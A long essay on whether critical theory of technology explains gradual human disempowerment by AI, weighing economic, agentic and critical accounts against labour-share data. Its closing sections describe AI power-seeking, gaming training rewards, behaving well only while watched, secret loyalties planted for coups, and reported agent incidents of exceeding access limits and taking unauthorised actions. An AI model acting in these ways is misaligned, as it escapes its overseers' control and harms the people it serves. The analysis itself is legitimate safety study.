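# Can critical theory of technology clarify the risk of human disempowerment by AI?

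## The question, the three accounts and how to test them

The critical theory of technology is a branch of social philosophy that studies how machines, procedures and technical standards distribute power among people. It grew out of the Frankfurt School, a circle of German Marxist thinkers formed between the world wars. The theory's best-known authors are Herbert Marcuse, a member of that circle, and Andrew Feenberg, Marcuse's doctoral student. Both argued that people in industrial societies can lose control over their lives through technical decisions that each look reasonable and efficient at the time.

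Researchers on artificial intelligence now describe a similar danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named it, and defines it as the slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover by AI. The open question is whether the older theory explains anything about this danger that other explanations miss, or only supplies a second vocabulary.

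There is reason to doubt that critical theory of technology can clarify this risk. Marcuse wrote about assembly lines, cars and television, and Feenberg about factories, pollution and computers, while most discussion of disempowerment by AI is among economists and AI researchers. A more serious difficulty is that the industrial society Marcuse described needs people to work and to keep wanting what it sells. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, disempowerment starts when institutions no longer need people very much. A theory of how a society binds the people it depends on may explain little about a society that can do without them.

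But any such point would come after a period in which people still work, vote and shop while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. That is close to what Marcuse and Feenberg studied: people who take part in a technical system without steering it. Some computing researchers already draw on this tradition. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) urges the field to challenge technological rationality and to stop treating a future shaped by AI as inevitable. These proposals are a programme for research and politics, and a theory can inspire a good programme even if it explains little.

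### From Marx to Feenberg

The line of thought begins with alienation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a problematic separation between a subject and an object that belong together. Karl Marx gave the idea its economic form in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts* of 1844, where he observed that workers grow poorer as they produce more wealth, and that their product comes to face them as an independent power. In this sense, people are alienated when their own activity and its products confront them as something foreign that they do not direct. For example, a weaver in a cotton mill makes cloth all day and owns none of it. The profit on the cloth pays for a faster loom, which eliminates the weaver's job. Nobody has cheated the weaver, whose own work built up the power that took the job away. Wood (1998), in *Alienation*, adds that Marx looked for the cause in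 the form of the work itself, which is why a higher wage would not cure it.

The sociologist Max Weber supplied the idea of rationalization, the replacement of custom and inherited authority with rules, calculation and expert procedure. Feenberg, in *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology*, illustrates it with the civil service. Families once passed public offices down like property, whereas a modern state separates the office from the person and fills the post with someone qualified. Few people would want to return to the old system, but officials must now follow the rules, and a citizen with an unusual case may find nobody with the authority to make an exception.

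The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács combined the ideas of Marx and Weber in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, regard the book as perhaps the foremost synthesis of the two. Its central term is reification, which means that relations between people come to look like fixed things. The going wage for a job, for example, seems as fixed as the weight of a brick, yet it depends on labour law, on bargaining and on how many people are out of work, all of which people could alter. Reification helps to explain why the weaver and the citizen put up with so much, because people who would argue with a decision rarely argue with what looks like a fact.

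Marcuse extended the argument to a period of rising living standards. Technical rationality (Marcuse called it "technological rationality") means judging action by its efficiency within a given system without asking whether the system's ends are good. A traffic engineer who widens a road to shorten commutes reasons in this way. The wider road may well be the best solution to the engineer's problem, but after enough such solutions a resident without a car can no longer reach a shop. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) thought whole societies now worked this way and called the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". Engineers often defend a method as neutral because it sets no goals. On Feenberg's reading, Marcuse replied that a method indifferent to goals can be used by whoever has the power to set them, so in practice it favours the powerful.

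Feenberg turned this sweeping charge into a claim about design. The claim rests on underdetermination, the idea that technical reasons alone do not settle which of several workable designs people choose. *The Mediation is the Message* (Feenberg, 2013) gives the example of the pavement ramp. Builders used to lay pavements that worked as pavements but blocked disabled people at every crossing. Once society accepted a duty to let disabled people move about freely, that duty became a measurement in the builders' specifications. Both designs are efficient, but for different sets of people, and the choice between them was political. Later users forget that choice was made and see only a normal pavement.

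This places Feenberg between two more familiar positions. Most governments treat technologies as neutral tools. The philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul treated technology as a force that overrides every other value. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, the 1991 book that set out the programme, Feenberg points out that both views let people take or leave a technology but not change it.

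Feenberg also differs here from Marcuse, who wrote about technology in general. Delanty and Harris find hardly any specific technologies in Marcuse's account beyond passing references to things like the television and the car. In *Critical Theory of Technology and STS*, Feenberg proposes looking instead for the bias of particular machines, bureaucracies and technical disciplines. The two also disagree about the remedy. Marcuse called for a new science and technology and rejected any return to pre-modern science, but never made clear what the new kind would be. According to Feenberg, Marcuse's demand could mean either an entirely new form of reason, which nobody can describe, or existing science used for better goals, which Marcuse had already dismissed as too little. Feenberg would instead keep existing science and change what people build with it, as in medicine, where the goal of health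 guides the technical work from the inside.

They also disagree about timing. Marcuse expected the change to follow a socialist revolution. Feenberg (2022), in *A New Concept of Reason?*, answers that social movements have been changing technical fields for decades without one, and concedes that so much resistance makes Marcuse's darkest fears look unfounded. Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, describes Feenberg's version of critical theory as basically optimistic about technology. This optimism is a weakness when the theory is applied to AI, because it assumes that the public has some influence over the people who design technology, through lawsuits, boycotts, votes or the threat to stop work, and AI may weaken that influence.

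### Three accounts of how people lose control

On the economic account, humans lose control because institutions stop depending on their labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep an economy or a state roughly in line with what they want. People steer it explicitly through votes and purchases, and they benefit from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve the people they depend on. A government funded by income tax has a motive to keep its citizens healthy, employed and more or less content. If it came to be funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, that motive would fade without anyone having to plan it.

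On the agentic account, humans lose control because an agent, either an AI system or a human group using AI, acquires power and keeps it. In the best-known version, an AI system has aims its makers did not intend, hides them for a time, and then secures an advantage that nobody can reverse. In another version, the agent is a company or political faction that uses AI to do work for which it once needed many people's consent. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a different danger, acknowledge that scenarios of misuse and of AI systems seizing an advantage have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. That work includes methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for signs of autonomy or misaligned aims.

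On the critical account, people lose control through the standards they use to judge whether technology is rational, and through the designs that result. Suppose a hospital compares scheduling software by waiting times and picks the product that shortens them most, which it does partly by removing the nurses' power to rearrange the list. The nurses object that they often know which patient cannot wait, but the comparison doesn't measure that, so they seem to be arguing for inefficiency. The hospital still needs its nurses as much as before, and no one has seized power. If such cases are common and their effects accumulate, the critical account identifies a distinct way of losing control.

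In other places the accounts overlap, which can make a theory seem stronger than it is. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg takes from Marx the idea of impersonal domination, in which a structure such as market competition can compel even those at the top, whatever their motives. A mill owner who refuses to buy the faster loom goes out of business. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about AI when they predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will lose their places to those who give in. The economic account therefore already includes the idea that competition compels everyone, though readers may take it for the distinctive insight of the Marxist tradition. The critical account has to add something about which machines the competitors build and why they build those.

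### Control, welfare and the feeling of control

All three accounts need a measure of what people stand to lose. Meaningful control is people's ability to understand what a system does, to change it, and to make that change last. If a city assigns children to schools by software, parents have meaningful control when they can find out which facts decide a placement, get a bad rule changed through the council or a court, and keep that change through the next update and the next supplier. Parents can have one of these abilities without the others. A city may publish all its code but ignore complaints. It may also change a rule after protests, only for the old rule to return months later because the supplier ships one product to two hundred cities.

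People can have control in this sense without doing the work themselves. Marcuse thought that centralised control of production could make individual autonomy possible, provided it directed production towards people's vital needs. Parents who hand school placement to software have delegated a task if they can take it back. Disempowerment begins when they can no longer do so, or no longer know what the task involves.

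Control is also different from welfare. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Growth figures would still look good. Marcuse made a similar observation about the consumer society of the 1960s. He conceded that its way of life was much better than before, and argued that this made people reluctant to change it. People can also have control without prosperity, as when a village governs its own irrigation but remains poor. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether losing control without losing comfort is a catastrophe or a fair bargain.

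The feeling of control is harder to set aside, because people usually know best how free they are. Marcuse denied that they always do. He thought freedom depends less on how many options a person has than on what the options are, and wrote that "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves." A shopper choosing from forty brands of phone may feel in charge but have no influence over what data any of them records. That point is sound, but Marcuse also made the stronger claim that a society can instil false needs, wants that keep people dependent on it, so that satisfying them is a sign of unfreedom. Someone must then judge which needs are false. Marcuse answered that only the individuals themselves can decide, but that their answer counts only once they are free to give it.

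That answer makes the theory untestable if both contented and discontented people count as evidence of domination. The definition of meaningful control avoids this problem because it concerns what people are able to do. An investigator can check whether parents got the placement rule changed, and whether it stayed changed, without first deciding whether their wish for a good school is truly their own.

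### The test

The same three questions apply to every case:

1. Does the critical account explain something that the economic and agentic accounts leave unexplained?
2. Does it predict something different?
3. Does it recommend a different remedy?

A theory that only renames the findings of the other two fails, however apt the names.

An explanation has to show how one thing led to another, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this standard to the literature on gradual disempowerment. Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe technology as driving events almost by itself, while society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the slide. Their account lacks what sociologists call a social mechanism, a recurrent causal process through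 which people, institutions and shared meanings shape how a technology spreads and what it does.

This demand is at least as hard for critical theory to meet. "Technical rationality took hold of the hospital" doesn't identify a mechanism. A plainer, testable claim would be that the purchasing committee ranked the bids by waiting time because the ministry publishes waiting times, and so turned down a product that let nurses reorder the list. The minutes of the meeting would show whether that was true. Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition also applies to Marcuse, who argued that advanced industrial society prevents effective opposition from arising. It applies much less to Feenberg, whose theory gives protest a central part.

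The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when power changes hands but the technology stays the same. If the trouble lies with a power-hungry agent, replacing that agent with a benign one should help a great deal. On the critical account it should help much less, because the old designs and measures keep subordinates in the same position. Feenberg's example is the Soviet Union, which abolished private ownership of factories but then imported Western machinery and management methods, and ended up with much the same control from above. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a one-party state had its own reasons to run factories by command and might have done so with any machines. A better test would be an organisation with decent motives, outside commercial competition, that adopts a system built around somebody else's priorities.

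Remedies need the same care, because nearly everyone who writes about AI and power recommends more public participation. Someone who accepts the economic account would try to preserve people's bargaining position, for instance by giving them a share of the income from AI. Someone who accepts the agentic account would test AI systems for dangerous aims and prevent any one group from gaining sole control of them. Feenberg's distinctive advice is to change both the design and the standard for choosing among designs, and to involve the people affected.

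That advice also has a rival within critical theory. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's next generation, regarded technology as more or less neutral within its proper domain and worried about its spread into matters that citizens should settle by discussion. Applied to AI, his view would mean keeping it out of certain decisions and otherwise leaving it alone. Feenberg objects that this leaves everything within that domain to owners and experts. In sentencing, for example, Habermas's approach could lead a court to ban software, while Feenberg's could lead it to make the supplier rebuild the software so that defendants can contest each factor.

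For each account, some findings would count against it:

| Account | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | People lose influence over an institution as it stops needing them | They lose influence while the institution still depends on their work, money and cooperation, or keep it long after the dependence has ended |
| Agentic | Some AI system or group gains lasting power as others lose it | Control declines all round and no agent ends up holding it |
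| Critical | Losses follow from particular designs and measures, and changing these restores control | No workable alternative design existed, or people changed the design and the measures and control did not return |

The entry for the critical account is the easiest to evade, since a critic can always say that someone might have built the technology differently. That claim is credible only if the critic can name an alternative that would have worked at the time, with drawbacks people could have tolerated, and can show who rejected it and why.

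## An economy that no longer needs human labour

The economic account should be at its strongest where an economy can run without workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such an economy might come about without a sudden leap in what AI can do. Their argument makes six claims:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
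2. People keep these systems in line through explicit steering and implicit alignment.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns its profits into political influence.
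6. If all the systems drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with coffee. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and can pay for it because someone else pays for the customer's work. None of them has to care about the customer. If employers stop needing the customer's work, the customer loses the income to buy coffee, and the suppliers lose their reason to provide it.

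The claim that explicit steering would also fade is more open to dispute. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. But a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments extended political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, and that they would lose less by taking those rights away from people they did not need.

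The argument also assumes that AI differs from earlier machines. Power looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate and interpret the answer. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect AI to do those things too. If there is always some valuable work that only people can do, institutions will still need them and the argument fails.

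### Why firms would replace people

Competition is the main pressure on firms to replace human labour with AI. Suppose an insurance company's staff take three days to check each claim, while a rival lets an AI system settle claims in minutes. Customers move to the rival, and the first company has to copy it or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to make firms hand over decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring, giving AI authority as well as routine tasks.

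Companies can copy an AI system but not a worker, which adds to the pressure to automate. A human claims adjuster needs years of training, while a company with one good AI adjuster can run ten thousand of them for the price of the computing power. Investors will prefer businesses that can grow like that.

Gaps in regulation give AI a further advantage, because employing a person brings income tax, social security contributions and safety rules, while using an AI system brings few equivalent costs. If the insurer pays 100 for an employee, of which 30 goes to the government, and an AI system would do the job for 80, the insurer saves 20 by switching and the government loses 30 in revenue. Without the taxes, the employee would have cost 70, so the tax system makes the AI system the cheaper option for the insurer.

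Finally, people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The insurer closes its trainee scheme because AI will probably be doing the work in five years, and students avoid the profession for the same reason. Five years later there are few experienced adjusters left to hire, so the forecast has helped to make the insurer dependent on the AI system, even if the system turned out worse than expected.

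The insurer's managers may regret every step, and none of them has to want power over anyone. Wages may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. This makes the theory harder to test, since both rising and falling wages fit it. A better indicator is the labour share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

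### Richer but weaker

A hypothetical country illustrates how the labour share and living standards need not move together. Its population and average prices stay constant, and all income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of companies, land and machines.

| Stage | Output | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Partial automation | 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |
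| Near-full automation | 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 |

Under partial automation, workers are a third richer than before, but owners, who used to receive two-thirds as much as workers, now receive four times as much. This leaves workers weaker whenever the two groups compete for the same thing, such as a plot of land or influence over which candidate can afford a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

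With near-full automation, workers are poorer than they were at the start, although output has grown eightfold. They gain only if output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. At an output of 400, they earn more than their original 60 if their share is above 15%. At 800, the threshold is 7.5%.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. It could begin even if workers' income rose from 60 to 80. Suppose they used to spend 30 on housing, food and energy. If data centres and rich owners bid up the price of land and power until those same goods cost three times as much, workers would need 90 to buy them. Cheaper entertainment might keep the average price level steady, but workers still could not afford the same housing, food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people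 need, and that trading might become too fast and complex for people to join or regulate.

These results would be quite different if workers owned a tenth of the capital from the start. Their total income would rise from 64 to 112 and then to 116, so they would never become poorer. Their share of the country's income would still fall, from 64% to 14.5%. A shareholder may also collect dividends from a company without directing it, especially if AI systems make its decisions faster than anyone can follow. Owners can lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

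Redistribution could raise workers' incomes even more. A tax of a quarter on owners' income at the last stage would raise 190 and bring workers up to 230, nearly four times what they had before AI. But more than four-fifths of that income would come from the government, so workers, whose labour used to fund the government, would now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden: a country repairs its economy by relying more on the state, just when the state has less reason to respond to its citizens. The same can happen when a state polices harmful AI-made culture and so gains control over what citizens hear.

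The labour share measures only part of people's bargaining power. A few crane operators can close a port by striking, although their wages are a tiny fraction of the cargo's value. But a country in which workers receive 5% of income probably has few workers left with that kind of leverage.

### The figures for 2026

Kulveit and colleagues say the American labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, but official figures no longer look so stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low in a series that goes back to 1947. Popular Information, an American newsletter, compares that with 63.9% in early 2000. The share for businesses fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%, according to the Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026).

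The Commerce Department uses a different measure, which divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

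These numbers do not show that the scenario is coming true. In a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, long before today's AI systems existed. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may have added to the fall in the past year or two, but the totals cannot show by how much.

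Employers also still want workers. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) points out that the unemployment rate was only 4.03% in November 2026 and wages were growing at an annual rate of about 3.65%, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Axios, 2026) treats the labour share as a measure of the relative power of workers and owners. If that is right, American workers have been losing power for 25 years while employers continued to depend on them. The economic account does not yet explain this. An economy may need workers in general while each employer finds it easier to do without its current workers, by moving a factory abroad or refusing to deal with a union.

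### What economists expect

Economists largely agree, at least in theory, that full automation would push labour's share of income towards zero. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) finds that this happens in every standard model of automation and growth once automation is advanced enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income, just as the rest of the world together earns more than Italy.

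The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) argues that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages will settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, because no employer will pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same job. According to Fortune (2026), all human brains together perform roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second, while the economy's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share of income would then become negligible. That would not by itself make anyone poor, because a tiny share of an enormous output can be more than a large share of a small one, as the invented country showed.

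Economists disagree much more about whether anything like full automation is near. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly all household and factory work. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the 14% now looks low. The economists' forecasts for that scenario are more useful. The median economist expected that 59.1% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2030 and 55% in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. They attributed about half of the decline to AI.

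Even with machines that good, these economists expected most adults to remain in the labour force a generation later. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. This forecast resembles relative disempowerment much more than a collapse of work. Their reasons for caution include shortages of energy and chips, and the decades businesses took to reorganise around electricity and computers. Such obstacles could delay the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues for a long time without refuting it.

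Other economists doubt that wages would fall for all workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three groups. Wages fall for workers who compete directly with AI, rise in line with the economy for those who make final goods, and rise faster than the economy for those who build AI or work alongside it. This result depends on people being needed to build AI. If AI systems could do that work too, the group that gains the most would lose its advantage.

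*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms instead of individual workers. In the model, a team of people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average person, but only while AI systems are poor at coordinating with one another. Once they coordinate well, large firms staffed mostly by AI can take over a market, and people may lose their jobs suddenly when their employers fail. A long period of stable employment would therefore be weak evidence that workers' jobs were secure.

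### What oil states suggest

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts how states and companies would behave after AI replaced most workers. No country has ever managed without its people's labour, so Drago and Laine draw on governments that have managed without much of their people's tax money. A government that lives on oil instead of income tax can neglect schools, roads and courts as long as it can export its oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, since oil still needs people to pump and guard it and eventually runs out.

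The evidence is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and an autocrat ruled each for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to the threat of revolt, which persuaded rulers such as Oman's to buy support with public services. This suggests that people can have leverage over a ruler who does not need their work, as long as they can still threaten to revolt.

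Norway's government had less need to rule by fear. The country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norwegians kept their influence when the state acquired another source of money, but the government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs its people for most of the rest. Norway is therefore at most a limited counterexample to the economic account. It shows that good institutions can survive a partial loss of the state's dependence on its people, but Kulveit and colleagues fear a greater loss.

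Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect people once AI is advanced. A ruler who grants welfare under pressure can withdraw it when the pressure eases, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions and in an economy that keeps people productive. Their argument therefore depends on people losing both their economic leverage and their ability to revolt.

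### Marx and Marcuse on the end of labour

Full automation can also seem highly desirable. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho accepts that AI might bring superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but examines the risk that it will instead concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Hope for full automation has a long history on the left, and its most famous source is a passage in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858.

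In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse quotes at length the passage in which Marx predicts that, as industry advances, wealth will depend less on how long people work and more on how well they apply science. The worker will move to the side of the production process and become its "supervisor and regulator". A society's wealth will then come from the knowledge its members share. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, working hours will stop being a measure of value, and an economy that runs on buying labour and selling its products will break down. Most people will no longer have to do surplus work to give a few the leisure to develop their minds.

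Marcuse thought that completely automating necessary work would free people from the machinery and give them time to build their lives. He did not think this would happen by itself. In 1960s America he saw partial automation, which sped up the work, strengthened management and put people out of jobs. Unions resisted it for good reason. But he expected competition with the Soviet Union to force Western companies to automate anyway, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive AI adoption even where people hesitate.

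Marx, Marcuse and the AI researchers thus all begin with an economy that has little use for human labour, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether profit depends on workers. Marx held that machines only pass on the value that went into making them, so profit comes from living workers, whom owners pay less than the value they produce. On that theory, owners and workers need each other, and an owner who automates everything destroys the source of his own income, so full automation ends the position of both. In the models that economists use today, owners can profit from anything scarce and useful they own, such as computing power, so full automation ends only the workers' position and leaves the owners richer than ever.

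Marcuse came close to noticing the problem. In the same chapter, he remarks that automation seems to cancel Marx's theory of how profit arises, because output comes to depend on the machines and not on the individual worker. Yet he argues that full automation is incompatible with a society based on the private exploitation of human labour. That is true almost by definition, but it does not rule out the society Kulveit and colleagues worry about, in which private owners don't exploit workers because they no longer need them.

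Marcuse is closer to the AI researchers on workers' leverage than his hopes suggest. He observes that skilled workers' independence once gave them power, because they could stop the machine. He also says outright that a smaller role for human labour in production means "a decline in political power of the opposition". This leaves a gap in his argument. He wants the producers to take control of production, but once automation is complete there are no human producers. AI may even take over the job of supervisor and regulator, which Marx left to human beings.

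Marx's hopeful conclusion holds only if people gain control of the machines while the economy still needs their labour, or if citizens can keep that control by political means alone. Norway offers some support for the second possibility. Marx's passage doesn't support it, because it assumes that the old owners will be overthrown without explaining who would overthrow them.

### Applying the three questions

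The critical account adds little to the economic account of this case. If employers and governments stop needing people, incentives are enough to explain why people lose influence, without appealing to technical rationality. Marcuse helps more with the years before that, when people could still resist. Kulveit and colleagues think growth might hide the loss of power, whereas Marcuse's point about comfort suggests that people might see the loss clearly and accept it. A survey could test this by asking people who have gained from AI whether they know how little say they have, and whether they mind.

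The model by Imas and colleagues allows for a period in which human teams and AI-heavy firms can both succeed. Feenberg's idea of underdetermination could also apply here, because technical performance would not force a company to replace its staff during that period. One reason to choose replacement anyway would be tax rules that make an employee look more expensive than an AI system. But Kulveit and colleagues already list those rules among the pressures on firms, and an ordinary economist would call them a distortion. To add anything, a critical theorist would have to find firms that rejected a workable design built around people, and show that they did so because of some standard other than cost.

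The agentic account is no better at explaining how the labour share falls, since the insurer's managers were not seeking power. It becomes relevant once the share has fallen and somebody owns the computing power. If a small group receives 95% of the income and can defend its position, power is concentrated, even if nobody set out to concentrate it. But if AI systems make the decisions and the owners only collect the proceeds, it is less clear that anybody holds power.

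Drago and Laine expect governments to cut spending on people who no longer bring in revenue, whereas Marcuse expected the ruling interests to accept the welfare state, reluctantly and gradually, because comfort keeps a population quiet. If labour's share of income keeps falling while welfare spending rises and protest fades, Marcuse will have been closer to the truth. But the rulers he described still needed workers and customers, so his prediction applies only to the transition to an economy that no longer needs human labour.

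The remedies also differ, though less than the vocabularies do. The economic account favours giving people capital or a guaranteed income. The surveyed economists were split on this policy, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against. Marcuse would have called it necessary but insufficient, because he counted free provision of necessities and minimal working time among the preconditions of self-determination and insisted that they were not its content. In the invented country, he would ask who decides how the owners' 760 is spent. Kulveit and colleagues ask this too, and call for stronger democratic institutions alongside taxes on AI. They regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because every country that adopts them loses some growth to countries that do not, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

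## AI companies that hand their research to AI agents

On the economic account, the machines that replace workers do what their owners want. Supporters of the agentic account doubt that the machines always will. They worry most about AI companies that hand more and more of their development work to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Any agents with aims their makers did not intend would then be helping to build their own successors.

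### How an AI system could gain power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in a 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what more power would allow them to do. They need not be conscious or hostile to people.

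Developers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, not by writing out its goals, and the system can earn the reward for the wrong reason. Suppose a company trains an agent to raise a new model's score on a set of test problems. The company wants a better model, but the agent may have learned only to raise scores. The company can't see the difference until the agent finds a way to raise the score without improving the model.

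Power helps with almost any goal. The agent would get a higher score if it had more computing time, access to files that its supervisors have closed off, and nobody able to stop it halfway. It has reason to seek these things even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means.

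People could still notice the problem and retrain the system, but they might not do so in time. A system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while its supervisors can still correct it, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Competition also pushes companies to cut testing short, and thousands of copies may be at work before anyone discovers the fault.

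Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
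| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate he soon raised to more than 10%. His first two claims look close to certain now that leading companies compete to build agents that speed up research. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%. The calculation is useful mainly for finding where people disagree. Multiplying many middling probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely, and the probabilities of the claims about alignment and correction are still the hardest to estimate.

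Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to how researchers usually make this kind of case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many define the dangerous system by its consciousness or sentience, or treat AI as humanity's rival. Few discuss the infrastructure AI needs or the power of the companies that own it. The objection about sentience does not apply to Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that the AI can plan. The objection about companies is harder to answer, because an AI system has computing power, accounts and permissions because somebody grants them, and Carlsmith's six claims refer to those people only through the word "incentives".

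### People who use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to take over a state today needs soldiers and officials to follow orders. Coups have collapsed because enough of them refused. AI systems could do the same work without refusing.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could staff the army and ministries with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train its models to secretly serve that person while appearing to serve users. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and break into other people's computers.

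Automated research makes each of these easier. A secret loyalty is hard to plant while hundreds of researchers look at one another's work, but much easier if a few executives direct AI agents that do most of it. The company might also pull far ahead of its competitors within months, leaving nobody else with systems good enough to detect or resist the plot. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and wider access to the most capable systems.

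In this version of the agentic account, the danger is that AI systems obey perfectly, so it can arise without misalignment. If a company solved Carlsmith's problem by building agents that did exactly what their operators wanted, it would make a coup easier unless it also limited what any operator could order.

### What the agents were doing in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sees a practical risk that its own models might misuse their access. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results.

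Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of less serious incident. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

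More serious incidents occurred earlier in the year, when Claude took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's investigation found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was working on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. These findings support the part of Carlsmith's argument about goals, since no one at the company wanted Claude to complete a task by doing harm. They give much less support to the part about power, because an agent that gets past a barrier to finish a task has not tried to keep what it gained or to stop people from correcting it.

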